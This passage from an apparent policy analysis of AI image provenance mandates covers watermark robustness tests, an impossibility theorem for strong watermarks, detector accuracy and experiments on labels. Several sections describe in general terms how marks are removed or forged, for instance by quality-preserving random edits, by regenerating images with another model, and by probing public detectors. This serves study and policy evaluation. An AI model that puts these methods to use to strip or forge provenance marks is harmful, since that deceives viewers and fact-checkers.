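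Stricter enforcement can therefore reduce the number of images that marks expose. If 10% of marked images were exposed, the ring would keep its hosted generator, lose $1,000 and have 100 of its advertisements exposed. At 40%, it would leave the hosted generator, and marks would expose none of its advertisements. The ring would still be worse off, because it would spend $2,000 instead of losing $1,000. Which regime is preferable depends on the goal, since strict enforcement makes fraud more expensive but reveals fewer fakes.

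The hoaxer's decision changes if a free website runs an unmarked model, because switching takes only a few seconds and even $1.20 is worth saving. Small hosted sites, which California's user threshold exempts, may therefore draw more casual users away from marked generators than downloadable weights do.

Some deceivers will give up instead of switching to unmarked generators. Suppose 70 of 100 deceptive images would have come from compliant generators without the law. After it passes, the makers of 14 switch to unmarked generators and the makers of another 10 give up. Marks expose about 18 of the 46 images still made on compliant generators, or 20% of the 90 in circulation. If nobody had given up, marks would have exposed 22% of the images, but 78 fakes would have gone unexposed instead of 72. Anyone who judges a mandate only by the share of fakes it exposes will therefore miss deterrence,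 or even count it as failure.

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models a platform that requires creators to disclose AI use. Each creator works without AI, uses it openly, or uses it secretly, and the platform sets the penalty for hiding it. An intermediate penalty is the most profitable, because a harsh one screens out creators with little credibility but also drives away valuable AI content. As AI content becomes more valuable, some creators start to conceal it. If real platforms make the same calculation, they will act on fewer provenance marks than they could, unless a law requires them to do more.

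*AI and Human Creativity on Content Creation* (2025) models competition between creators and finds that watermarking is more effective when few people remove the marks. Its model addresses whether skilled creators stay in the market, so deception needs separate treatment. *The Economics of Model Collapse* (2026) works out subsidies for data of known origin. It assumes that buyers can always detect the provenance signal and acknowledges that forged provenance would require a different kind of model. These papers help little in estimating d, which depends on how deceivers choose between marked and unmarked generators.

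### What a missing mark shows

A mandate also changes what people can conclude from an image without a mark. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the change. Suppose that 3,000 of 10,000 images are synthetic and that half of those carry a readable mark. Suppose also that the detector falsely flags 0.1% of real photographs, the rate Google's engineers used in their benchmark.

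The detector finds marks on 1,500 synthetic images and wrongly reports one on 7 of the 7,000 real photographs. A reported mark is thus correct 1,500 times out of 1,507, or more than 99% of the time. Among the 8,493 images without a reported mark, 1,500 are synthetic, so a missing mark lowers the chance that an image is synthetic only from 30% to about 18%.

If only 5% of synthetic images carry a readable mark, an unmarked image has about a 29% chance of being synthetic, and the viewer learns almost nothing by checking. Detected marks also become less reliable, because there are still 7 false alarms but only 150 correct detections, so a reported mark is right about 96% of the time.

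*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes signed metadata as evidence when present and uninformative when absent, which fits the 5% case well. Absence becomes more informative as coverage rises, but only slowly. Nearly 98% of synthetic images would need readable marks to bring the chance that an unmarked image is synthetic down to 1%.

The starting figure of 30% is also too low for the pictures that reach a fact-checker, because people send in pictures they already doubt. If 70% of those are synthetic and half of the synthetic ones carry marks, an unmarked picture still has a 54% chance of being synthetic. The average coverage also overstates marking among people who have a reason to avoid it, because it includes advertisers and illustrators who don't. With the invented figures for the state-linked operation, only 2.4% of its images would carry a readable mark, so finding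 none is almost no evidence about whether a state made the picture.

The figure of over 99% for a found mark assumes that nobody forges marks. If forgers put marks on 1% of the real photographs, a found mark would correctly identify an AI-generated image about 95% of the time, and the forgers would presumably choose the photographs that someone most wants to discredit. Signed metadata is supposed to prevent such forgery, but *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a formal security analysis that the current C2PA specifications don't achieve their claimed security goals, and advises against relying on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence.

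#### False assurance

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The False Positives of AI Watermarking* argues that watermarking laws could backfire by making people trust deepfakes that lack a watermark. Some viewers may treat a missing mark as proof that a picture is real. By the calculation above, they would be wrong about 18% of the time if half of synthetic images were marked. Survey experiments in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that partial labelling did make unlabelled content seem more authentic.

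The other way affects even careful viewers. Someone who correctly lowers the probability that an unmarked picture is fake from 30% to 18% will be right on average, but will also find a foreign agency's forged photograph of a flooded station more credible, although nothing about the forgery has changed. Every company that complies makes all unmarked pictures slightly more credible. Genuine photographs also gain from this, and there are far more of them, so the effect can still be worthwhile unless the few unmarked fakes do most of the harm.

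Hidden marks can mislead people only once software turns them into labels. A platform that reads marks more often therefore exposes more fakes but also gives its users more reason to trust unlabeled images.

Signing genuine photographs would counteract some of this. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has argued that platforms should fingerprint real media instead of chasing AI content, according to *Dream machine*. If 40% of the real photographs in the example carried a trustworthy record from the camera, and no fake did, a picture with neither a camera record nor an AI mark would have a 26% chance of being synthetic, up from 18%. Viewers would be right to be more suspicious of such pictures, but this would disadvantage people with older cameras, whose genuine pictures would also look more doubtful. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) recommends focusing on pictures whose authenticity matters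 most, such as official announcements, election information and widely read news, and accepting that the rest of the internet will remain noisy.

### The impossibility theorem

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how far better watermarks can raise the survival rate s. The paper calls a watermark strong if an attacker with bounded computing power cannot erase it without noticeably worsening the content. A weak watermark withstands only a specified set of changes, such as alterations below a certain size. The theorem applies to strong watermarks and rests on two assumptions about the attacker.

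- The attacker can judge quality, meaning whether an altered picture answers the original prompt as well as the first one did.
- The attacker can make random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough such changes can lead from any good picture to practically any other.

If both assumptions hold, strong watermarking is impossible. Even without knowing the secret key or the provider's watermarking scheme, the attacker can obtain an image at least as high in quality as the original that the detector almost always treats as unmarked.

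This is because a detector that rarely flags unmarked pictures must treat the great majority of possible good pictures as unmarked. If a thousand different pictures of a flooded station would serve a hoaxer equally well, only a few of them can count as watermarked, and the hoaxer can use any of the others, even if its details differ from the original. The theorem would be less of a concern if the hoaxer had to keep one exact picture.

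The assumptions can fail when a prompt has only one acceptable answer, but then no watermark is possible either, because the provider has no alternatives to choose from. Fábrega and colleagues observe that legislators often overlook this and demand a mark on every output. The exception hardly matters for photographs, since many different images of a scene can look right.

The theorem describes the attack as efficient but doesn't specify how many hours or dollars it would take. The running time depends on how many changes are needed before the result no longer depends on the starting picture, and the theorem assumes this number is manageable. It could be small enough for a phone to handle or too large for a casual hoaxer to wait for. In *Watermarking in the Sand* (2023), Edelman, Zhang and Barak, three of the researchers, write that their own implementation does "not work perfectly or very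 efficiently", though they expect attacks to get easier as models improve. In their paper, the researchers report removing marks from three text watermarks and two image watermarks with only minor loss of quality.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions on watermarked text. In all 4,555 trials, language models correctly identified which of two originals an altered text came from, so the changes had not erased the influence of the starting point. The best automated judge of quality scored only 77% against human judgements. Attacks removed the watermark from 26% of texts on average, and from about 10% once the researchers counted only texts that human reviewers found as good as the original.

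These results cast more doubt on the practical threat than on the theorem. A text can lose its watermark long before it loses all traces of its origin, so the tracing test is stricter than a test of watermark removal needs to be. The averages also hide large differences between combinations of attack and watermark. The most successful combination removed the mark from 75% of texts, or 49% after human review. The reviewers were ten volunteers, and success rates for text don't show how often attacks would succeed on images. The study is more useful as evidence of how much time an attack can take. One editing tool took 213 seconds per step, and the researchers allowed it up to a hundred steps, or almost six hours for a single text.

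Later theory has not made a strong watermark look more achievable. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) derives a limit without either of Zhang's assumptions, for the case where errors affect the parts of a watermarked output independently. Designers meanwhile treat the original attack as a test to pass. *BitMark* (2025), which describes a watermark for a class of image generators, lists it among the attacks that a robust scheme should withstand. Passing that test with today's tools would show that removal is currently difficult, which is compatible with the theorem.

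The result makes the phrase "as far as this is technically feasible" in the AI Act, and similar words in California's law, very important for legislators. Under the theorem's assumptions, a provider could never comply with an absolute duty to make watermarks irremovable. It can comply with a duty to make removal difficult, and laboratory tests can measure how difficult removal is. The theorem is irrelevant to anyone who starts with an unmarked open-weight generator, since there is no watermark to remove.

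### Burden and deterrence

Critics object that a mandate burdens honest users and companies while missing the dangerous ones. Lisinska and Castro, in *The AI Act's AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep*, point out that the Act's requirements conflict, because a sturdier watermark usually has to change the picture more, which can lower its quality. They want the EU to enforce the duty only for types of media where the technology is provably secure and robust. Under the theorem, that condition could postpone enforcement forever. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, add that labels may stigmatise legitimate uses of AI, because the harm in disinformation comes from falsehood and intent rather than from the tool. An honest charity that labels the AI image in its appeal may lose donors, while a fraudster can avoid that loss by using an open-weight model that adds no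 label.

The objection about stigma is stronger for text than for fabricated photographs. Bologa argues in *AI's Rubberstamp* that a text watermark may show only that a writer wanted help with English. A fake photograph misleads because people believe the event happened, and a mark showing that the picture is synthetic corrects that belief.

Several critics would punish harmful use instead. Ball, in *The Deepfake Challenge*, favours holding people liable for spreading malicious AI content over unenforceable mandates, and the Center for Data Innovation (2024) prefers targeted responses to problems such as misinformation and deepfakes. This would spare the honest charity. But liability depends on finding the deceiver and bringing a case, so it does little about casual hoaxers or foreign intelligence services. It works best against domestic fraudsters and stalkers, who are poor targets for marking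 because they have strong reasons to switch to unmarked generators. A country can use both approaches, since they cover different people.

Defenders of mandates concede that determined deceivers will get around them, but argue that most people aren't determined. In interviews by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, some experts thought a watermark might be hard for the average person to remove but would not deter a motivated one. Zhang and colleagues, despite their theorem, accept that weak watermarks can make misinformation "more expensive or inconvenient" to produce. Brookings' *Detecting AI Fingerprints* likewise treats detection as one tool among several.

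The strength of this argument depends on whether the many people deterred would have made fakes that matter. Preventing a thousand joke images may do less good than exposing one serious forgery. But casual fakes can overwhelm fact-checkers during a flood or an election, and marks that sort out the easy cases automatically would leave more time for the hard ones. A mandate could therefore help against state operations even if it never marks their images.

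### Comparing with the right baseline

Both sides often argue from the total harm that AI images could do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose looking at marginal risk, which is the risk that open models add beyond closed models and older technology. Their framework has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
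2. Establish how much of that harm already happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk beyond those defences.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations of open-weight models still don't systematically compare them with such baselines.

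For the fake flooded station, existing harm includes edited photographs and genuine pictures of an older flood with a new caption. A state agency with a skilled graphics department could have forged the scene twenty years ago. Open-weight generators make the forgery cheaper and quicker for the agency, but they give a new ability mainly to people without such a department. A mandate that fails to reach the agency therefore leaves it able to do something it could already do. Even a mandate that drove every deceiver away from AI would not end deceptive imagery, because some of them would go back to putting new captions on old photographs.

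For non-consensual sexual images, by contrast, Kapoor and colleagues find that open models add considerable risk, because people without technical skill can use versions fine-tuned to depict a particular person. Many of the models run on an ordinary laptop or phone, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible. The researchers consider it more promising to act against specially tailored models and against distribution of the images. Even if every such image carried a provenance mark, the mark would do little for the victim, since the humiliation doesn't depend on viewers believing the picture is real. Mandates should therefore not be judged on harms that don't work by deception.

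The framework can also assess the gap that open weights leave in a mandate. The added harm comes from deceptive images that people make with unmarked open models and would not otherwise have made with editing software or a hosted generator whose mark was lost. This harm has to be weighed against the benefits of open models, which Kapoor and colleagues say include innovation, scientific research and transparency. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) warn that some proposed rules, such as liability for downstream harm, would hurt open developers disproportionately, and suggest that regulators sometimes do better to act at choke points further downstream. Platforms are such a choke point for images, but they can only read marks that somebody has added.

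### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The disagreement is largely about displacement, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers could count how many deceptive images came from compliant generators before and after a duty took effect. They could use 2 December 2026, when the EU's grace period ends, or January 2027, when California's platform duties start. A larger shift from hosted to open-weight generators than in places without a mandate would support the critics. The defenders would have the better case if hoaxers kept using hosted generators or posted fewer fakes.

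Any sample used to measure displacement, meaning people switching to unmarked generators, has to come from a source that doesn't depend on marks. Fact-checkers recognise marked images more easily than unmarked ones, so their collections may contain too many marked images and make displacement look small. It is also difficult to identify which generator made an unmarked image. A fall in the number of marked fakes could mean that people switched generators, but it could also mean that they removed the marks or that platforms did so accidentally.

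Audits of platforms can measure r by uploading marked images and tracking what happens to them. Experiments on false assurance need to show people unmarked real photographs as well as unmarked fakes, because greater trust in the real photographs is a benefit to weigh against misplaced trust in the fakes. Case reports provide evidence on state-linked operations, where the main unknown is how often staff use a hosted generator for convenience and keep using it after investigators have caught them.

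## Laboratory tests of watermarks and detectors

Laboratory tests can measure how likely a mark is to survive until somebody checks the image. Researchers mark a large set of images, alter them as people and platforms do, and count how many marks a detector still finds. They have little reason to test signed metadata this way, because a screenshot always removes it, so most tests concern imperceptible watermarks.

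### How a robustness test works

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version of Google's watermark that partner companies can use, on 10,000 photographs. SynthID is added to a finished picture, so the test works equally well on pictures that AI did not make. The engineers applied 30 changes that anyone can make with a phone or computer, covering colour, noise, image quality, geometry, overlaid text and logos, and combinations of several changes. They tried each change at a random strength and at its most severe, within limits at which human raters still found the picture usable.

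A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a detector that called every image watermarked would never miss a watermark. The engineers chose a threshold at which, on average, 0.1% of unmarked photographs set off the detector after the most severe changes. They kept that threshold throughout, because someone who checks an image from the internet doesn't know how it has been changed. They say earlier studies neglected this, which made watermarks look more robust than they would be in use.

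The test also has to measure image quality, since it is easy to make a watermark robust if it can be visible. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, an independent study for the European Commission, Fritz (2026) suggests rough limits for two automatic measures. One compares the pixels of the marked and unmarked images, and the other compares their structure.

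Google's engineers relied more on human raters. For each watermark, they collected 10,000 ratings of AI-generated pictures, half of them watermarked. The raters looked for flaws without seeing the original. Two rival watermarks did well on the automatic measures but left flaws that people noticed. A provider could therefore meet numerical limits like Fritz's with a watermark that annoys its customers. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws, and StegaStamp, an older academic design, added the most.

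### Ordinary handling

The table gives the share of watermarks that the detectors found in Google's test. WAM and VideoSeal come from Meta and TrustMark from Adobe.

| Change to the picture | SynthID-O | WAM | VideoSeal 1.0 | TrustMark-Q | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 99.98% | 100% | 100% |
| All changes, random strength | 99.98% | 91% | 89% | 79% | 72% |
| All changes, most severe | 99.72% | 83% | 77% | 69% | 67% |
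| Image quality, most severe | 99.99% | 99% | 99.98% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Geometry, most severe | 99.97% | 76% | 52% | 26% | 16% |
| Combinations, most severe | 98.06% | 56% | 31% | 21% | 27% |

Loss of image quality, such as compression causes, barely affected these five watermarks. Geometric changes did much more harm to all but SynthID-O, because they move the pattern away from the position the detector checks. Combined changes were the hardest test and also the most realistic, since a picture that someone crops, filters and posts goes through several changes.

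SynthID-O outperformed the rival watermarks by a wide margin, but Google chose the image changes used in the test and had trained SynthID-O to withstand a wide range of them. The rivals ran with their default settings, and their designers may have prepared them for a narrower range. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test because SynthID-O is available only through partnerships. Fritz finished the study in October 2025, the month Google's paper appeared, and thought too little information about SynthID was public to judge it.

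Fritz also found that researchers had no shared benchmark for watermarks. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice can use their own documented tests to show that their marks are robust, and regulators may review those tests. Two companies could both report that 99% of their marks survived, even if one altered its images much more severely than the other.

Cropping is the simplest way to lose part of a watermark. *Where is the Watermark?* (2025) tested a design that marks a picture block by block. Its detector found more than 90% of watermarks when up to 30% of the picture's area was randomly removed, and between 76% and 91% when half was removed, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Detection was more reliable in larger pictures because more marked blocks remained. A hoaxer who crops out a logo in the corner would therefore rarely remove this kind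 of watermark by accident.

Gowal and colleagues report no separate figure for screenshots. A screenshot usually resizes and recompresses a picture and may crop it, so the closest evidence is their results for combinations of changes. Those results suggest that SynthID-O would survive nearly every screenshot and that some of the other watermarks often would not.

Changes to a picture can also make a watermark's message unreadable while the watermark itself is still detectable. SynthID-O can carry a 136-bit message, which could identify the company or model that made the picture. After the most severe combinations of changes, the detector read 89% of the bits correctly. The engineers tested it without adding redundancy to the message, which can correct some errors. A detector shared by several companies may therefore be able to detect a watermark without being able to tell whose it is.

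The invented figures for casual hoaxers were based on the assumption that 80% of marks survive. Far more would survive ordinary handling if the watermark were as robust as SynthID-O. But survival could be close to zero if the generator adds only metadata, as China's rules allow, and the platform strips it.

### Editing with another AI model

People can now edit a picture by describing the change they want. A hoaxer could make a picture of a railway station with a compliant generator, then ask a second, unmarked model to add a flood. The second model redraws much of the picture, which could erase the watermark even if the hoaxer never thought about removing it.

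In *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, Lee and Cho (2026) tested eight watermarks against five AI editing methods. For each combination, they used images based on 100 captions and made five kinds of edit, such as swapping an object or changing the background. They then applied seven further changes separately, including compression and blur.

Seven of the eight watermarks were still detected in at least 98.6% of images after the main editing test. The eighth, a 2023 design called Tree-Ring, was detected in 63% to 80% of images, depending on the editing method. After one further change, detection rates fell to 36% to 47% for Tree-Ring and 80% to 93% for ZoDiac and PRC, but stayed above 99% for the best four watermarks.

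Over a series of five edits, Tree-Ring's detection rate fell from 98% to 6%, while five of the other watermarks were still at 100%. But an edit can weaken a watermark without lowering its detection rate. Lee and Cho measured the gap between the detector's scores for marked and unmarked images. After a single edit, the gap shrank to between 56% and 70% of its original size for the six watermarks they could measure reliably. The scores for marked images were still above the detection threshold, but there was less room for further damage.

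Lee and Cho allowed about 1% false alarms, ten times Google's rate, so their detection rates would probably be lower under Google's limit. They designed two of the eight watermarks themselves, but this probably matters little for the general result because other researchers' watermarks did at least as well. They also varied the strength of the pattern in two designs. A stronger pattern left a larger gap after editing but changed the original picture more.

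### Deliberate attack

Cao and colleagues distinguish robustness, a watermark's ability to survive changes, from security, which includes protection against forgery. A watermark can survive every phone filter and still fail when somebody tries to remove it. Fritz reports that watermarks are widely recognised as not robust against advanced alterations, and finds it hard to conceive of one that would fully withstand another AI model recreating the picture. Zhang and colleagues' impossibility theorem supports this view. Lee and Cho's high survival rates are consistent with it, because ordinary editing keeps much of the original picture and doesn't target the watermark.

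Google's engineers say SynthID withstood tests against some weak, freely available tools that recreate images, but they publish no success rates for deliberate attacks. They say they aim to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to carry out on a large scale, a weaker goal than making removal impossible. Attackers also have an advantage because Google has to keep its watermark invisible to satisfy its customers, while a hoaxer may accept a few visible flaws in a picture that people will only glance at on a phone.

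Public detection tools let an attacker check whether an attack has worked. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting the number of checks a user can make. The EU's Code encourages such limits, but it also requires unlimited free access for fact-checkers, journalists and independent researchers. Providers will have to verify who belongs to these groups, because otherwise an attacker could claim to be a researcher.

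Laboratory tests can measure how often attacks on watermarks succeed, but not how often people attempt them, and the survival rate in use depends on both. Suppose 99% of watermarks survive ordinary handling and 20% survive a deliberate attack. If one deceiver in twenty attacks the watermark, about 95% survive overall, and if half do, about 60% survive. According to Fritz, there is little to no experience with deployed watermarks or the attacks they face in practice. Attacks may be rare even where they are easy, because anyone prepared to put in the effort can use an unmarked open-weight generator instead.

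Fritz reports that researchers have also forged watermarks without going through the provider's process, and that these forgeries often pass other detectors too. Forgery matters most for real photographs. Someone accused of a crime could put a forged AI watermark on the photograph that proves it, then invite journalists to run the detector. Researchers call the benefit of dismissing a true image as AI-generated the liar's dividend. Robustness can make the problem worse, since a detector that tolerates many changes to a watermarked picture may also accept a picture that the provider never marked. Google ties each watermark to the content of its picture to make copying harder. Its engineers also suggest accepting a watermark only if the picture matches a fingerprint in the provider's database, which would require the provider to keep such records.

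### Marks built into the weights

A watermark's robustness matters little when home users can skip the watermarking step, as they can with a downloaded copy of FLUX.2. If developers of open-weight models want the watermark to appear by default, they have to train it into the model.

Stable Signature, from 2023, watermarks pictures from a common type of image model, which first creates a compressed version of a picture and then uses a component called the decoder to turn it into pixels. *Visual Watermarking in the Era of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that Stable Signature puts the watermark into the decoder's parameters. The method's designers first trained a program to read hidden messages, then adjusted the decoder until every picture it produced carried the same message. The user doesn't have to run any extra code. The watermarking company Imatag has published a model based on this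 method on Hugging Face, so the method is usable outside the laboratory.

Fritz also describes a method that builds the mark into the main part of the generator, so that a developer can give each copy of a model its own mark. An investigator could then trace a picture to a particular copy. With open weights, this would work only if the developer gave every downloader a different copy and nobody passed theirs on.

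Many later watermarks work during generation without being part of the weights. Tree-Ring hides its pattern in the random noise from which the model starts, and the software on the user's computer supplies that noise. Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models*, steer the model during generation towards a picture that an existing detector will recognise as marked. Their method requires no retraining and can be combined with a watermark in the decoder, and they report no significant change to the picture. But whoever runs the model also has to run the steering, so a home user can leave it out as easily as a watermark added after generation.

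The EU's Code encourages model makers to provide "model watermarking", but it describes this as watermarking during generation. A company could follow that advice with a method like Tree-Ring and still publish weights that produce unmarked images on a home computer.

#### Further training

People often train open-weight models further, for example to imitate a style or depict a particular person. This changes the weights and can weaken a mark in them. Neither Fritz's study nor Lee and Cho's benchmark measures how long a mark in an image model's weights lasts under such training. The best figures on this come from models that write text.

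*OpenMarkX* (2025) trained a watermark into a text model and then trained the model further. The detector found the watermark in 70% of texts after 300 training steps and in 37% after 1,500. The best results from competing methods were 48% and 23%. The test allowed a false-alarm rate of 5%, so a platform that checked a million unmarked texts would wrongly flag 50,000. At the 0.1% rate in Google's image test, the detector would have found fewer watermarks.

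*OpenStamp* (2026) compared several built-in text watermarks while training the model on up to about 60 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). All of them weakened, including one named Unremovable. The paper also cites earlier work in which a watermark stayed strong in general text but weakened in answers to instructions, so a developer who tested only general text would have overestimated its strength.

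Image watermarks might be more or less durable than this. People who adapt an image model to a new style usually don't change the decoder, so a watermark there could survive a lot of ordinary training. That training would be more likely to damage a watermark spread through the rest of the model. Until researchers test this on current image models, there is little reason to trust claims that a built-in watermark is permanent.

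#### The cost in image quality

Fritz writes that Stable Signature and similar methods often reduce image quality and are less robust when another AI model recreates the picture. The loss of quality is a commercial problem for developers because they compete on quality and their users can choose an unmarked model instead.

A watermark can also reduce variety across a set of pictures without making any single picture worse. Gaussian Shading, a watermark from 2024, draws the starting noise for every picture from one region that depends on a secret key, so a large set made with the same key is less varied. PRC avoids this by choosing a new region for each picture, but it was less robust than Gaussian Shading in Lee and Cho's test. The difference was small before they added further changes.

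#### Why it is harder to stop someone who has the weights

People who use an image generator through a website see only finished pictures, and the provider can limit their requests, keep records and close their accounts. Someone with a copy of the weights can study the model's internal workings and make as many pictures as their hardware allows, and nobody will notice failed attempts to remove the watermark. Google's engineers say it is more achievable to defend against attackers with limited outside access than against a determined attacker who can see everything. When the watermarking software is public, they consider removal so easy that they regard forgery as the more important threat.

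They also warn that publishing one watermarking model could help attackers defeat related ones that the company keeps private. Google therefore has a reason not to give developers of open-weight models the watermark it uses in its own products. A separate watermark would avoid that risk, but fact-checkers' tools would have to recognise one more mark.

A weak watermark is also harder to replace in an open-weight model than in a hosted one. A company that hosts its generator can switch to a better watermark for new images at any time, although its detector must still recognise the old one. A developer of open weights can publish a new version, but existing copies of the model still produce the old watermark, and anyone who has learned to remove it can keep using them.

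Built-in marks can still be useful. A casual hoaxer who installs a model through a convenient app will probably leave its settings alone and might not know that it adds a watermark. Against that person, a default mark could work almost as well as one applied by a website. It would do much less to stop a fraud ring with a technician, or anyone who downloads a version with the mark already removed.

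### Detectors that need no mark

Forensic detectors are the only software in these tests that could recognise a picture from an unmarked generator. Most are trained on large sets of AI images and photographs to tell the two apart. According to Fritz, many classify 80% to 99% of images correctly under controlled conditions, but they do worse on pictures from generators not included in their training data.

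*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested detectors on images from 33 generators. B-Free, one of the better detectors, was right 98.9% of the time on an early version of Stable Diffusion, 78% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 60% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. On Z-Image, a recent open-weight model from Alibaba, it was right 76% of the time.

Even after retraining, B-Free scored 95% on early Stable Diffusion but only 63% on GPT-Image-1.5. Neither generator was in its training data, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the drop. Newer generators may leave fewer traces, or they may differ more from what the detector learned. In either case, developers have to keep collecting new examples, and a deceiver can switch to a newly released model.

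#### Images from circulation

Laboratory collections often contain files straight from a generator. Deepfake-Eval-2024 was an early attempt to test detectors on real-world material instead. *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (2026) included 1,975 Deepfake-Eval-2024 images in its tests. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) took images from X posts with Community Notes, which are corrections written by the platform's users.

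For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed news events and false claims to collect 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated publicly, with evidence of how each was made. They also collected 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Most of the AI images illustrated misleading claims or news, though some came from disclosed uses such as advertising campaigns.

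The test covered 24 detectors: ten conventional detectors that judge only the picture, six language models adapted for forensic work, and eight general-purpose AI models that can look at images. The table gives the average results for each group and for the best single model. The last column is calculated from these results, assuming that 5% of the images a platform checks are synthetic.

| Detector | AI images found | Photographs wrongly flagged | Share of flags that would be correct |
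|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional detectors | 28% | 12% | 11% |
| Language models adapted for forensics | 39% | 18% | 10% |
| General-purpose AI models | 52% | 6% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model | 60% | 1.6% | 67% |

If a platform checked a sample of 10,000 images, of which 9,500 were real photographs and 500 were fakes, an average conventional detector would wrongly label about eight real photographs for every fake it labelled correctly. Even Gemini would miss 40% of the fakes and wrongly label about 150 real photographs, which would make a third of its labels wrong. A watermark detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly label only about ten real photographs.

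Every conventional detector scored below its average on eight other benchmarks when tested on these images. One built by Yu and colleagues averaged 95% on the other benchmarks and 61% on theirs, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. B-Free, which did so well on early Stable Diffusion images, detected only 36% of the fakes. Running several detectors doesn't fully solve this, because many of them make the same mistakes. At least three-quarters of the detectors misclassified the same image as real for 37% of the AI images.

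The general-purpose models also drew on information outside the picture. When fakes appeared inside social media posts, Gemini detected 78% of them from the full post but 60% after the researchers cropped out the surrounding text and interface. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 62% to 34%. Captions and visible logos had given away some of the fakes. The models can also use their knowledge of events. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because it knew that the sign had survived the fire. Such knowledge is useful to fact-checkers, but it will not be available in the first hour of a new disaster, when a forged photograph can spread fastest.

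Small edits are another weakness. In one case from the collection, somebody submitted a photograph as proof that a fire hazard was gone, but AI had removed two parked vehicles from it. Nearly all of the picture was genuine, so a detector had little to find. Yu and colleagues compared 20 edited pictures with their originals and found local changes that most detectors missed, even when those detectors had correctly accepted the original. A watermark works better for small edits if the editing program marks the whole output, but someone who edits at home with an unmarked model won't add one.

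The collection includes only fakes that someone had documented as made with AI. It may therefore omit the most successful forgeries, in which case detectors would do even worse against them. The photographs include unusual public events, which may be easier to mistake for AI images than ordinary family pictures, so false alarms on everyday photographs could be rarer than the table suggests.

These results support the Code drafters' judgement that forensic detectors were not yet mature. The Code lets companies show forensic results only to verified experts, who are more likely to treat them as a lead than as proof. Platforms in China, by contrast, must tell every viewer when they suspect that an image is AI-generated.

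A platform can get better results by training its own detector. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) describes one that was right 86% of the time on Chameleon, a public set of realistic AI images, more than 20 points ahead of earlier methods. However, Chameleon's images come from websites where artists and AI enthusiasts display their work, and Yu and colleagues argue that such pictures can differ from everyday photographs. This result therefore doesn't show how well the detector would work on forged news pictures.

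The platform ran the detector on every post with more than 500 views, or millions of posts a day. It combined the results for each account and showed fewer posts from accounts that published a lot of AI content, except those with high engagement. Combining results is a sensible way to use an imperfect detector, because a few errors matter less when an account has posted hundreds of pictures, but it does little against a new account that posts a single forged photograph. The platform measured success by how much people used the service rather than by how many accounts it had wrongly demoted.

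## Experiments on how viewers read labels and their absence

In the formula for the exposed share, an image counts as exposed once somebody reads its mark and acts on it, for example by adding a label. But a label protects people only if it makes them believe a false image less or pass it on less often. Researchers study this with survey experiments, in which they randomly assign people to see the same social media post with or without a label and compare the groups' answers.

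Researchers usually report the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If a label lowers belief by 0.14 standard deviations, the typical person who saw it believes the claim about as much as someone at the 44th percentile of the group that saw no label.

### What an "AI-generated" label changes

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in the United States, with 3,223 people in October 2023 and 4,356 in December. Each participant saw one post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Most participants saw a label in a small banner under the image. Participants first said how likely they were to share or react to the post, then did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's claim.

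In the October experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations. It lowered people's stated willingness to share the post by only 0.04 standard deviations in October and 0.07 in December, and both drops could be due to chance. In October, the labels "Manipulated" and "False" lowered belief by 0.27 and 0.23 standard deviations and also made people less willing to share, though the difference in belief between "False" and "AI-Generated" was within the margin of error.

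People often share a picture because it amuses them or concerns something they care about, so they may pass on an image they don't believe. This does little harm while the label stays attached. But if the next person sees a screenshot without the label, they don't benefit from the first person's scepticism.

The wording of a label matters for provenance mandates because watermark detection can show that AI made a picture but not whether its caption is true. A platform can automatically add "AI-generated" to every image with a readable mark, but it needs a fact-checker before it can add "False". Mandates therefore make it easy to apply the label that discourages sharing least.

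Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found a larger effect on belief. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, mostly about politics. Six had AI-generated or AI-altered images and six had real news photographs. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had happened. The label "AI-generated" lowered the rating by 0.27 standard deviations, or about 9 points on a 100-point scale. The label may have been more informative in this study because participants could compare the AI images with real photographs, while Wittenberg's participants saw only one post. But both estimates are imprecise enough that the true effects could be the same.

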